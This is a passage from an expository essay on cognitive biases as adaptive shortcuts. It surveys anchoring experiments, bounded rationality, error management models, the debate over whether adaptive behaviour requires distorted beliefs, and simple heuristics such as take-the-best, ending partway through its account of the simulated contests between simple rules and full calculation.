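# Cognitive biases as adaptive shortcuts: the evidence for and against

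## What it means to call a bias an adaptive shortcut

A cognitive bias is a tendency for judgments to depart in one direction from a stated standard, such as the true value or the rules of probability. Psychologists have named hundreds of biases since the 1970s and trace many of them to heuristics, which are simple rules for judging or choosing that use only part of the available information or cut thinking short. Someone who judges how common an illness is by how easily cases come to mind is using a heuristic. If that person overestimates how common the illness is after a week of news about it, the overestimate is a bias.

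Researchers have long disagreed about how to interpret these biases. Some see them as faults in human reasoning. Others, many of them evolutionary psychologists and biologists, see them as by-products of rules that serve people well when time and information are short, or even as part of what makes those rules good. "Adaptive shortcut" is a convenient label for this more favourable view, but it covers several claims that need different evidence.

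### The wheel of fortune

*Judgment under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), describes a well-known demonstration of a bias. Participants estimated several percentages, including the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. Before each estimate, they watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They had to judge whether that number was higher or lower than the true percentage, then reach their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate for the African countries was 25% in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel stopped at 65.

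The two wheel numbers differed by 55 points and the two medians by 20, so more than a third of an arbitrary difference carried over into the answers. The medians were 25 and 45 percent, so whatever the true share was, at least one was off by 10 points or more. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

This pull of a previously considered number on a later estimate is usually called anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number, move away from it and stop too soon. The starting point can also come from a person's own partial calculation. In another of their demonstrations, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other group saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median estimate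 of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. If the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little, those who began with 8 × 7 would have had a higher starting point, and both groups would have ended up too low.

The same article also supports a favourable view of heuristics. Tversky and Kahneman compared them with a rule people use to judge distance by eye: the more sharply they see an object, the nearer it seems. The rule is mostly sound because distant objects do look more blurred, but in haze it makes people overestimate distances. Heuristics, they wrote, are "highly economical and usually effective", though they also lead to errors. Lejarraga and Hertwig recall that a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments had treated the mind as a fairly good intuitive statistician, a conclusion that Tversky and Kahneman rejected seven years later. According to Boudry, Vlerick and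 McKay in *Can evolution get us off the hook?* (2014), a negative slant then came to dominate the research, and the founders' remarks about usefulness were overlooked.

### Simon's bounded rationality

The idea that minds have to economise is older, and its main source is the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon criticised "economic man", the figure in economic theory who knows his options and their consequences and can compute which is best. He wanted an account of rationality that fitted the information and computing power organisms have in the environments where they live. He later called this bounded rationality. He observed that some of the limits on choice lie within the organism, such as an animal's top speed and its capacity to calculate.

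One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The seller sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Another example is chess, where Simon estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. By looking only for clearly won positions and checking the opponent's replies to them, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two middle-game positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* calls this kind of strategy satisficing, which means going through the options until one is good enough and then stopping.

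Simon allowed that the shortcuts people use might not be the best available, even at the level of complexity an organism can manage. Bounded rationality therefore gives a reason to expect shortcuts of some kind, but leaves open whether any particular shortcut is a good one. Later writers disagreed on this point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* places Simon and the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer among those who change the standard of good reasoning to suit limited minds, and presents Kahneman and Tversky as researchers who find that people fail to meet the standard.

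### Unequal costs, scarce data, scarce time

Defenders of biases rely on three arguments, which they often run together.

A bias can be adaptive when one kind of error does more harm than another. A false positive is acting as if something is there when it is not, and a false negative is failing to act when it is. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, use the smoke alarm as an example. Its makers set it to go off too readily because a missed fire does far more harm than a false alarm over burnt toast. This setting produces more errors in total than a more balanced one, but it leaves the owner better off. Many scientists have the opposite bias because they consider a false positive the worse mistake. According to error management theory, natural selection likewise favours minds that make the less harmful error more often in order to avoid the more harmful one.

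When data are scarce, a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one. A method that fits a small sample closely also fits the sample's random quirks, which distort its predictions. A rule that ignores most of the information picks up fewer of these quirks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, very simple rules have predicted new cases better than linear regression, a standard statistical method that gives each piece of evidence its own weight, particularly when there were few past cases to learn from. Researchers call these less-is-more effects.

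The remaining argument is that time is limited, so a rough answer now can be worth more than an exact one later. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, imagined someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Strict rationality would require this person to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Resource rationality means making the best use of limited time and mental capacity, taking into account the effort of thinking as well as the consequences of error. It does not justify every quick guess. The students at the blackboard were too low by a factor of about 18 in one group and 79 in the other, and answers that inaccurate are useful only when little depends on them.

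Of these arguments, only the one from scarce data implies that the shortcut is more accurate than the full calculation. Someone who guards against the more harmful error is wrong more often, and someone in a hurry accepts a less accurate answer. The arguments also lead to different predictions. If a simple rule is more accurate because it ignores noise, a larger sample should remove its advantage. A bias that comes from haste should shrink when people have more time to think, and one that comes from some errors being more harmful than others should change when those harms change.

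None of the three fits the wheel of fortune neatly. If people feared guessing too high more than guessing too low, both groups would have lowered their estimates, which would not explain why the gap depended on the wheel. A random number also could not make anybody's estimate more accurate. At most, one could argue that numbers in ordinary life, such as a price tag or a colleague's guess, usually carry information, and that the habit of relying on them leads people astray when the number comes from a wheel. Saving time or effort seems the most likely explanation, since stopping an adjustment early takes less of both. But then people paid for accuracy should have adjusted further, and Tversky and Kahneman found that they did not. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a person who knows almost nothing about the membership of the United Nations may have nothing further to think through,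 however much they are paid.

### Three senses of "adaptive"

The word "adaptive" is ambiguous too. A biologist who calls a trait adaptive usually means that natural selection shaped it because it helped ancestors survive and reproduce. A psychologist may mean that the individual learned it from feedback. In everyday use, it means the trait is useful to the person who has it today.

A tendency that evolved or was learned from experience may not be useful now. Boudry and colleagues cite the craving for fat and sugar, which served people well when such food was scarce and now makes many of them obese. People can also learn a false rule from experience. Tversky and Kahneman describe experienced flight instructors who had noticed that trainees usually landed worse after praise for an exceptionally smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one. The instructors concluded that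 praise does harm and criticism helps. In fact, an exceptionally good or bad landing tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the instructor says, an effect called regression toward the mean. A rule may also be useful without having evolved or been learned from experience, such as one a trainee has just read in a manual.

Evidence for one sense is therefore not evidence for the others, and sometimes it counts against them. In *Adaptive rationality*, Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009) argue that selection shaped the fear of snakes and the aversion to food that people and other animals acquire after a single bout of sickness. Fast cars and obesity kill far more people today, yet they do not provoke the same caution. This poor fit between caution and present dangers supports an evolutionary origin. Tversky and Kahneman proposed a different origin for the heuristic of judging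 frequency by what comes easily to mind. They suggested that people learn from lifelong experience that they recall common things faster than rare ones.

People can also keep using a shortcut after it stops being useful. The recognition heuristic means preferring whichever of two options one has heard of. It often works, for example when guessing which of two cities is larger, because people tend to hear more about large cities. But Boudry and colleagues point out that advertisers exploit it by spending on brand recognition instead of quality.

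### Which standard

A bias is a departure from a standard, so anyone who alleges a bias has to name the standard. The simplest standard is the truth, and the estimates of the African share depart from it.

The rules of probability are another standard, and they can be used to find an error without knowing the true answer. Tversky and Kahneman showed people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely each person described was to be an engineer. Some participants were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone is an engineer equal the odds before reading the sketch, multiplied by how much better the sketch fits engineers than lawyers. Both sets of participants read the same sketches, so the second factor cancels when their odds are compared,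 and the odds should differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4. The two sets gave essentially the same probabilities. For a sketch that contained nothing relevant to either profession, both answered 50 percent.

Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that consistency alone is a weak test. A gambler who thinks tails is more likely after every run of heads can hold a consistent set of probabilities. Those probabilities conflict only with the gambler's belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones.

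One can also judge a bias by its payoff in money, food or whatever else the person wants, or by reproductive success, the only standard to which natural selection responds. Johnson, Haselton and colleagues (2013) stress that payoff and reproductive success differ. Suppose a bird needs ten grams of food to survive the night. One patch always yields eight grams, while another yields twelve grams half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky patch yields only six grams on average, but it is the only one that gives the bird a chance of surviving.

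Much of the disagreement over whether biases are adaptive depends on the standard used to judge them. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues distinguish biases in cognition, which can be optimal, from biases in outcomes, which are suboptimal. Researchers can also mistake cautious behaviour for a biased belief. People fasten seat belts without expecting a crash, so an observer could not tell what they believed from that action alone. McKay and Efferson (2010) make this point against error management theory in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, arguing that accurate beliefs combined with a cautious policy can produce the same lopsided behaviour as biased beliefs.

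### Haselton and colleagues' sorting of biases

Haselton and colleagues (2009) give the most useful overview of the case for biases as adaptive shortcuts. They sort the evidence for bias into three groups.

| Group | Why people seem biased | Examples they give |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | A rule that works well in most circumstances fails in some | The recognition heuristic; hindsight bias, the tendency to remember having expected what in fact happened |
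| Error management effects | The less costly error wins out | Hearing a sound that grows louder as changing faster than an equivalent one that fades, so that an approaching object seems to arrive early |
| Experimental artefacts | The researchers set an unnatural task or applied the wrong standard | Some cases of ignoring base rates, as with the engineers and lawyers |

Unlike the other two groups, the artefact group attributes the apparent bias to the test. Its best-known case is the Linda problem, in which participants read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They then rank how probable it is that she is a bank teller, and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable than the first, yet in the figures that Haselton and Buss reproduce, 82 to 88 percent of people ranked it higher. When the researchers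 asked how many of 200 such women would fit each description, the error rate fell to 20 percent. Haselton and Buss concede that some tendency towards the error may survive the rewording. The result is therefore better evidence that people handle different formats differently than that the error was never real.

The sorting calls for caution because its heuristics group mixes rules that save time with rules that are more accurate than a full calculation, and because it has no group for plain flaws. Haselton and colleagues admit that flaws exist, such as the blind spot that the back-to-front human retina leaves in each eye, but they expect flaws to be rare or minor. They base this prediction on evolutionary theory, and the sorting does not test it. They also say that the groups overlap. Anchoring is not among the examples in their table, though it would presumably belong with the heuristics.

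Different kinds of evidence support different claims about a bias. Researchers can use a mathematical model to prove that a bias would be beneficial under stated conditions, but not that those conditions held for human ancestors or that people have the bias. Computer comparisons show how accurate a rule is on a given set of data, but not whether anyone uses it. Experiments can establish that a bias exists and whether time, pay or the consequences of errors change it. They reveal much less about its origin, and Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) warn in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that the usual experiments bear little resemblance to the world in which animals and people evolved. If monkeys or foraging peoples show the same bias, modern schooling is an unlikely cause, though they could all have learned it from similar experience. Real bargaining has stakes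 that laboratories lack, but in records of house sales, a high sale price may reflect a better house rather than a high opening price.

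## Models of natural selection when some errors cost more than others

Biologists have mostly used algebra to work out how selection acts when some errors do more harm than others. A modeller supposes that an animal meets an ambiguous sign, specifies how much each kind of mistake would harm it, and calculates which policy leaves it best off on average. There is little dispute about the calculations, but researchers disagree about what they imply for minds, particularly whether an animal or a person must hold a false belief to follow the best policy.

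### The smoke alarm in numbers

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) compares the body's defences to a smoke alarm. Anxiety, coughing and vomiting are unpleasant but usually do little harm, while failing to produce one of these defences when it is needed can be fatal. Nesse's worked example is a noise that may come from a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and gives complete protection, while a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000 calories.

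| | Lion present | No lion |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 100 calories | 100 calories (false positive) |
| Stay | 10,000 calories (false negative) | 0 |

Running uses 100 calories whatever made the noise. Staying carries an expected loss of 10,000 calories multiplied by the probability of a lion. The two are equal when that probability is 1%, so the animal should run from any noise more than 1% likely to be a lion. For noises right at that threshold, 99 of every 100 runs will be unnecessary. Nesse writes that 99% of all responses will be false alarms, which is a little too high, because the animal also runs from noises that are more likely to be a lion. The overall share depends on how well the animal can tell lions from wind. As Nesse points out, better information lets it reduce false alarms without taking more risk.

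The result is still surprising, and Nesse recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he did not believe the calculation at first. It is useful in medicine. If most coughs are unnecessary, doctors can usually suppress a cough without harm, but too much suppression after surgery can lead to pneumonia.

### Responding to a sign that never means danger

The evolutionary biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko extended this reasoning in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (2009). In their simplest case, a single sign, such as a rustle in the grass, is followed by a predator with probability *p*. An animal that responds, say by hiding, loses feeding time worth *c* whether or not a predator comes, and gains *b* if one does. Compared with ignoring the sign, hiding brings *pb* − *c* on average, so selection favours hiding when *pb* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*b*. Nesse's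 lion rule is the same inequality with *c* = 100 and *b* = 10,000.

Now suppose that trees rustle too, that predators never follow the rustling of trees, and that the animal confuses the two sounds 30% of the time. *c* is 0.1 and *b* is 1. Out of 100 sounds, 50 come from grass and 50 from trees.

An animal that responds only to what sounds like grass will react to 35 real grass rustles and, by mistake, to 15 tree rustles. Those 50 responses cost 5 in total. Predators follow a share *p* of grass rustles, so the net gain is 35*p* − 5, which is better than ignoring everything once *p* passes 1/7. An animal that responds to both sounds reacts all 100 times, for a net gain of 50*p* − 10. The extra 50 responses gain 15*p* more and cost 5 more, so responding to both sounds is better than responding to grass alone once *p* passes 1/3. Selection then favours an animal that hides from rustling trees,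 although rustling trees never mean danger.

The number of errors a policy makes is a poor measure of how well it does. If half of all grass rustles precede a predator, 25 of the 100 sounds signal real danger. The three policies then compare as follows.

| Policy | False positives | False negatives | All errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore both sounds | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Respond to what sounds like grass | 32.5 | 7.5 | 40 | 12.5 |
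| Respond to both | 75 | 0 | 75 | 15 |

The best off of the three animals makes three times as many errors as the one that ignores everything. An animal with perfect hearing would do even better, gaining 20, because it could hide from grass alone and miss nothing.

The result holds only if the animal confuses the two sounds often enough. Responding to the tree sound benefits the animal only if the rate of confusion multiplied by *p* is greater than *c*/*b*. With these values of *c* and *b*, an animal that confuses the sounds 10% of the time or less should never hide from trees, even if every rustle of grass brings a predator. Foster and Kokko concluded that superstitious behaviours are "an inevitable feature of adaptive behavior in all organisms, including ourselves", and Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues quote this with approval in *The evolution of error*. "Inevitable" is too strong, because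 the inequalities also give conditions under which selection removes the superstition.

In this model, superstition means any response to a sign that has no connection with the outcome. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had earlier applied the word to pigeons that repeated useless movements. Foster and Kokko deliberately assumed nothing about what the animal believes, so their result holds for bacteria as well as for birds.

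### When danger lasts

These calculations treat each noise as a single event, with costs that stay fixed. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics behind them, gives a general rule for such cases. The animal should respond when the sign is more likely under danger than under safety by at least this factor:

odds against danger before the sign × (cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a false negative)

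Suppose that a lion is nearby on one occasion in 1,000, so the odds against it are 999 to 1. A needless run uses 100 calories, and staying when there is a lion loses 9,900 more calories than running would. Multiplying 999 by 100/9,900 gives about 10, so the animal should run from any noise that a lion is at least ten times as likely to make as the wind is. If lions are nearby on one occasion in 100, the factor falls to 1, and the animal should run from any noise that a lion is even slightly more likely to make than the wind is. Under this rule, the more often lions are nearby, the more readily the animal should run.

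Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, found that when an animal has to decide repeatedly, it should often wait for a stronger sign of danger before fleeing if predators are more common, which reverses this prediction. In their main model, an animal uses one unit of energy at every step and gains two if it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is present or if its reserves reach zero, and it reproduces when its reserves reach ten units. The researchers calculated the best threshold for fleeing at each level of reserves, and this threshold rose as they increased the probability of a predator from 5% to 10% and then to 20%.

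This is because fleeing only postpones the risk. An animal that flees is hungrier afterwards and still has to feed, in a place that will be just as dangerous next time. If predators are rare, it can skip a meal at every suspicious sound and catch up later, but if they are common, it would starve by doing so.

In their model, the harm from each error is the drop in an animal's chance of reaching reproduction. With predators present 10% of the time, an animal with five units has an 86% chance if it flees and a 90% chance if it forages safely. A needless flight therefore lowers its chance by about five percentage points, while an animal that forages next to a predator loses the whole 86% chance it would have had by fleeing. This ratio of roughly 18 to 1 justifies fleeing at a 5% chance of a predator. Both losses depend on how dangerous the environment is, so a modeller cannot raise the danger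 without recalculating them.

When Trimmer and colleagues added a constant risk of dying from something the animal can't control, such as disease, the best policy became more cautious as predators went from rare to fairly common, then bolder as they became very common. If danger comes in spells that soon pass, waiting makes sense again and the standard prediction returns. They cite an experiment in which cichlid fish that had lived with high risk reacted less strongly to alarm cues, as the repeated-decision model would predict.

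To predict how easily frightened the survivors of a dangerous past should be, one would therefore also have to know how long the dangerous periods lasted and what people lost each time they ran.

### Accurate beliefs and lopsided behaviour

The models so far concern what an animal does, whereas error management theory is usually a claim about what people think. McKay and Efferson base their objection on this difference, arguing that accurate beliefs can lead to the same lopsided behaviour as biased ones.

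They distinguish biased behaviour from biased cognition, which earlier writers had conflated. Behaviour is biased when a person's mistakes are mostly in one direction, whereas cognition is biased when the person's beliefs depart systematically from Bayesian beliefs, which probability theory prescribes given earlier expectations and the evidence. Proponents of the theory had defined adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", so anyone who runs from a rustle would count as believing in the lion.

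Take an animal with perfectly Bayesian beliefs that wants only to keep its costs down. Let *z* be the cost of the dearer error divided by the cost of the cheaper one, and let *p* now stand for the probability of danger once the animal has taken the evidence into account. If it responds, it risks the cheaper error, at an expected cost of 1 − *p*. If it does not, it risks the dearer one, at an expected cost of *pz*. Responding is better when *pz* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

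*p* > 1/(1 + *z*)

When the two errors cost the same, the threshold is one half, so the animal acts on whichever possibility is more likely. The threshold falls to a third when failing to act costs twice as much as acting needlessly, and to a tenth when it costs nine times as much. In the lion example, staying when there is a lion costs 9,900 calories more than running, and running needlessly costs 100. The ratio *z* is therefore 99 and the threshold is 1%, which matches Nesse's figure.

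The first increases in the cost ratio lower the threshold most. Going from equal costs to a ratio of two lowers it by 17 percentage points, whereas raising the ratio from nine to ten lowers it by less than one. McKay and Efferson found the same pattern for individuals whose choices follow the payoffs only loosely. At the setting they plot, such an individual must be 87% sure of danger to respond nine times out of ten when the costs are equal, 58% sure when one error costs twice as much as the other, and 8% sure when it costs 20 times as much.

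The rule also accounts for Foster and Kokko's superstitious animal. The animal loses 0.1 by hiding unnecessarily, and 0.9 more by failing to hide from a predator than it would have lost by hiding. This makes *z* 9, so it should hide whenever the chance of a predator is above 10%. When a rustle seems to come from trees, there is a 30% chance that it came from grass. If half of all grass rustles signal a predator, the chance of a predator is 15%, and the animal should hide. An animal that knew all this and believed nothing false about trees, grass or predators would behave just like one convinced that rustling trees were dangerous.

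People with different beliefs can behave in the same way, so behaviour alone does not show what someone believes. For example, two walkers might both step around every long dark shape on a path. One thinks there is a 15% chance that the shape is a snake and that a bite would be ten times as bad as a needless detour. The other thinks there is a 60% chance and considers the two outcomes equally bad.

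McKay and Efferson also consider how sure the person is that the errors differ in cost at all. If *q* is that degree of certainty and *z* is the ratio of the two costs, the threshold for responding becomes 1/(2 + *q*(*z* − 1)). Someone who is certain that one error costs five times as much as the other responds at any chance above one sixth. So does someone who is only half sure that there is a difference but would put it at nine times. Endless other combinations lead to the same behaviour, including some in which one of the three quantities (the estimated chance, *q* or *z*) pushes the person the wrong way and the others make up for it. Overreacting doesn't require a mistaken belief, since people cough more often than they need to simply because coughing does less harm than disease.

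McKay and Efferson argue that if error management theory is only the claim that people should lean towards the less harmful error, it restates expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. The more interesting claim is that a false belief can itself be adaptive. They object that an accurate belief combined with a cautious policy does at least as well, and usually better. For example, someone in the path of an approaching object does best by knowing exactly when it will arrive and moving early. A false belief helps only if something stops selection from producing accurate ones.

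Suppose an animal always acts on whatever seems more likely than not, and selection has made it overestimate the odds of danger ninefold. A true chance of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, then seems like an even chance, so the animal responds to any true chance above 10%. An animal with accurate beliefs does the same when *z* is 9. But unlike the accurate animal, the deluded one can't change its threshold when *z* changes. If it also took *z* into account, it would correct for the difference between the errors twice and respond to any true chance above 1.2%.

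Marshall and colleagues distinguish between biases in cognition and biases in outcomes, a distinction that fits these cases. An animal that runs from the wind 99 times out of 100 shows no bias in outcomes as long as running is worthwhile. Whether it also has a bias in cognition is hard to investigate, because only the individual experiences the belief. Marshall and colleagues argue that explaining cognitive biases may require biologists to study how the mechanisms that produce behaviour evolve, and what limits they impose.

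### What the constraints reply assumes

Johnson and colleagues accept that a person could in principle manage errors with accurate beliefs and a cautious policy, but argue that the limits of brains and evolution may prevent this. People rarely know the probabilities and costs needed for the calculation. They often don't notice their errors or how those errors affect their survival years later. A built-in bias might also have used fewer of the body's resources or allowed faster decisions. It might have been easier to evolve because the machinery for it already existed. Selection might also have produced the bias because it was the best solution within a few small steps. Even if a better solution existed, a population could not reach it through a long series of changes that made it worse off.

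Each of these is plausible, but Johnson and colleagues say only that it "might have" happened. They do not measure the costs of calculating or of bias, so their reply shows that an adaptive false belief is possible. Several further assumptions have to hold for it to be likely.

The reply compares a false belief only with a full calculation, and leaves out a third option, a low trigger for action. A smoke alarm works this way, with no beliefs or calculation. Evolution could likewise make an animal quick to run without changing its estimate of how likely a lion is. A low trigger is also fast and takes little computation, and it leaves the estimate accurate for other uses. The limits on calculation are therefore a reason to expect shortcuts, but not a reason to expect distorted beliefs rather than low triggers. Selection would favour distorted beliefs only if the estimate were easier to change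 than the trigger. The most promising case would be an animal that already acts on whatever seems likeliest in many situations and can't easily change that habit in just one of them.

A fixed bias also requires the costs of error to stay lopsided in the same direction for many generations. Johnson and colleagues list many things that change how much risk is worth taking, including hunger, age, population density and the time of day. Small birds, for example, feed more riskily as evening approaches because they have to store enough energy for the night, so a bias that suited them in the morning would be wrong by dusk. If the bias instead rises and falls with these conditions, something in the bird is tracking the costs, which makes it harder to argue that such tracking was too difficult to evolve.

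McKay and Efferson suggest that the constraint on forming accurate beliefs might be that a general-purpose mind has to accept poor beliefs in one area to get good ones in another. They point out that this is hard to reconcile with evolutionary psychology. Evolutionary psychologists tend to picture the mind as many specialised parts, and selection could tune each part separately if the parts worked independently. McKay and Efferson find it more consistent to suppose that the brain tissue needed for accurate inference requires too many resources, and they leave it to others to find out whether it does.

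Johnson and colleagues also argue that such biases should be the norm among animals, because two errors almost never cost exactly the same and even a small difference is enough to favour a bias. Small differences in cost have large effects on the best behaviour but much smaller effects on how well the animal does, and selection depends on how much the animal loses by behaving less than ideally. Suppose that every probability of danger from 0 to 100% is equally common. An animal that ignores the costs and acts on whatever is likelier then loses only 12.5% more than the ideal animal when one error is twice as costly as the other, but 2.8 times as much when it is nine times as costly. Selection for a bias is therefore weak when the asymmetry is small, and a distorted belief that caused even modest trouble elsewhere in the animal's life could cancel the gain.

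They also cite as support more than a dozen studies, from Pascal's wager on the existence of God to models of animal signalling, whose writers all reached the same logic though few cited one another. This convergence is good evidence for the principle that one should lean towards the less harmful error, but it is not evidence about beliefs, since a Bayesian who weighs the harm from each error would arrive at the same principle.

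The critics have since tried to distinguish between the two explanations. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, recruited 670 people at the University of Zurich for a guessing task. A die determined whether a hidden state was red, with a probability of one third, or blue. Each person saw a private clue that was right 60% of the time and then guessed the colour for money. In one version both errors cost the same. In another, guessing blue when the state was red cost twice as much as the reverse. The researchers also varied the instructions for the red state. Some participants read that the experimenters would reward and punish them, while others read only that their income would rise or fall. The first wording was meant to trigger a bias proposed by some evolutionary psychologists, a tendency to attribute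 events to an unseen agent.

Doubling the cost of one error raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%. Changing the wording had no detectable effect. Someone who applied Bayes' rule correctly, worked alone and cared only about average earnings would never have guessed red when the costs were equal, because even a red clue raises the chance of red only from 33% to 43%. Doubling the cost lowers the threshold for guessing red from one half to one third, so that person would guess red after every red clue, or about 47% of the time. Participants guessed red more often than this in both versions, but their increase of about 42 percentage points was close to the ideal increase of about 47.

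The experiment suggests that ordinary people can weigh costs, at least when they are told the costs and the odds. It is weaker evidence against evolved biases. As Efferson and colleagues acknowledge, the wording may have failed to trigger a bias that exists. A few words in the instructions are a weak substitute for an enemy hiding in the dark. The experiment also gave people written payoffs, which our ancestors did not have.

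The model accompanying the experiment shows how strong a bias must be to overcome experience. People in it receive a stream of clues and watch what others choose, but the bias makes them misread some clues as signs of danger. Suppose they assume each clue is right 60% of the time, so in a safe world they expect 40% of clues to signal danger. If the bias raises the share they read as danger to 60% or more, their beliefs drift towards danger whatever they first believed. With a weaker bias, beliefs that start far from the truth still move towards it on average, though they never settle on it. A mild inherited bias would therefore be hard to detect in people who have had plenty of chances to learn, except where their beliefs are already close to accurate.

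### Overconfidence as a disputed case

Error management can favour boldness as well as caution, when missing an opportunity is the worse error. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2011) models two individuals who may each claim a resource. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, at some loss to both, and the stronger one wins the resource. Each misjudges the other's strength by a certain amount, upwards or downwards with equal chance, and claims the resource if it thinks itself the stronger.

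An individual that overrates itself by exactly as much as it misjudges its rivals' strength will never walk away from a fight it would have won, but it will sometimes fight stronger rivals. When the resource is worth more than one and a half times the cost of fighting, the gains outweigh the losses and only overconfident individuals persist in the population. When it is worth less than a third of the cost, underconfidence does better. Between these values, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and an accurate population can also survive if the misjudgements are small. In simulations where the misjudgements followed a bell curve, overconfidence prevailed once the resource was worth about 0.7 times the cost of fighting, and accurate self-assessment was stable only at the exact point where overconfidence and underconfidence balanced.

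Johnson and Fowler argued that this explains why overconfidence is so common, and warned that it should be strongest in unfamiliar situations, where people can least judge their rivals. Marshall and colleagues found explanations based on overestimating one's chances in a conflict still lacking in crucial respects. One difficulty is that individuals in the model always claim the resource if they think they are stronger, however valuable it is and however harmful the fight, so they can take account of the stakes only by changing their estimate of themselves. Accurate individuals lose because the model does not let them also be bold. Johnson and Fowler show that their overconfident individuals behave as if they were calculating the expected result of each contest and demanding a certain premium for the risk. They suggest that overconfidence is a shortcut that may have taken less effort or time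 than that calculation, but the model cannot show this because its equations leave out the effort and time that thinking takes.

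## Computer comparisons of simple rules and full calculation

The models of costly errors assume that the probability of danger is known. A real animal has to estimate it from the cases it has met. People also have to rely on limited experience when they judge which of two schools is better or which customers will come back. When the cases are few, a simple rule may be more accurate than a full calculation, as the argument from scarce data predicts. Since the 1990s researchers have measured this advantage by running both kinds of method on the same data.

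### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a commuter who has just moved house wants to know how long the new journey takes on average. The true average is 43 minutes, and single journeys vary around it with a variance of 100, so they typically differ from it by about 10 minutes. The commuter could time *n* journeys and average them. This estimate is not systematically too high or too low, but traffic jams on a few journeys can distort it, and its expected squared error is 100/*n*. Alternatively, the commuter could ignore the timings and always guess 40 minutes, which is off by 3 and so has a squared error of 9.

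The average has an expected squared error of 100 after one timed journey, 20 after five, and 9.1 after 11, which is still slightly worse than the fixed guess. After 12 journeys the error falls to 8.3, and the average is better from then on. A commuter who ignores the data therefore does better for the first 11 journeys, even though the data are free and the stopwatch is exact.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, rest their case for heuristics on the formula behind this example:

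total error = bias² + variance + noise

In statistics, bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average answer over all possible samples. Variance measures how much its answers scatter from one sample to the next. Noise is the unpredictability of the outcome itself, which no method can remove. The fixed guess has a bias of 3 and no variance, while the average has no bias and a variance of 100/*n*. If the commuter wants to predict tomorrow's journey instead of the long-run average, noise adds 100 to the expected squared error of both methods. After five journeys, the fixed guess still has the lower error, 109 against 120, but the proportional difference is much smaller.

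Flexible methods have the same problem. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to random samples of 30 days from London's temperature record for the year 2000. More flexible curves fitted the sampled days more closely, but as flexibility increased, the error on new observations fell at first and then rose. A fairly simple curve, a degree-4 polynomial, predicted best. They also invented a climate whose true pattern was a degree-3 polynomial. A degree-2 curve predicted this pattern better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve can reproduce it.

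### Take-the-best

The best-known simple rule in this research is take-the-best, a four-step rule that Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*. People can use it to judge which of two options scores higher on some measure when they can't look up the answer. The paper's running example is which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The rule uses cues, which are facts that hint at the answer. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right option when it distinguishes between the two. For example, when only one of the two cities has a football team in the top league, that city is larger 87% of the time, so this cue has a validity of 87%.

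1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you know both, recall whether each has the feature with the highest validity.
3. If one has it and the other does not, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. If the cue does not separate them, move to the next most valid cue. If the cues run out, guess.

Take two invented cities, both familiar, with these features.

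| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 91% | yes | no |
| Team in the top football league | 87% | no | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | no | yes |
| Has a university | 71% | no | yes |

Neither city is the capital, so the first cue does not help. The second cue, the exposition, favours A, so a person using take-the-best chooses A without considering football, trains or universities. Tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each city, favours B by three to one. Weighting each cue by its validity also favours B, by 2.36 to 0.91. Earlier decision theorists had dismissed rules like take-the-best as unreasonable because no number of lesser cues can outweigh a higher one, in this case the exposition.

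### The contests

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tried take-the-best on all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. They simulated people who recognised from none to all of the cities and knew from none to all of nine facts about each city they recognised. Recognised cities were larger than unrecognised ones in about 80% of comparisons, a figure taken from a pilot study of 26 Chicago undergraduates. Averaged over all states of knowledge, take-the-best and weighted tallying each gave the right answer 65.8% of the time, multiple regression 65.7% and plain tallying 65.6%. Take-the-best used an average of 5.9 of the 20 pieces of information available for each pair.

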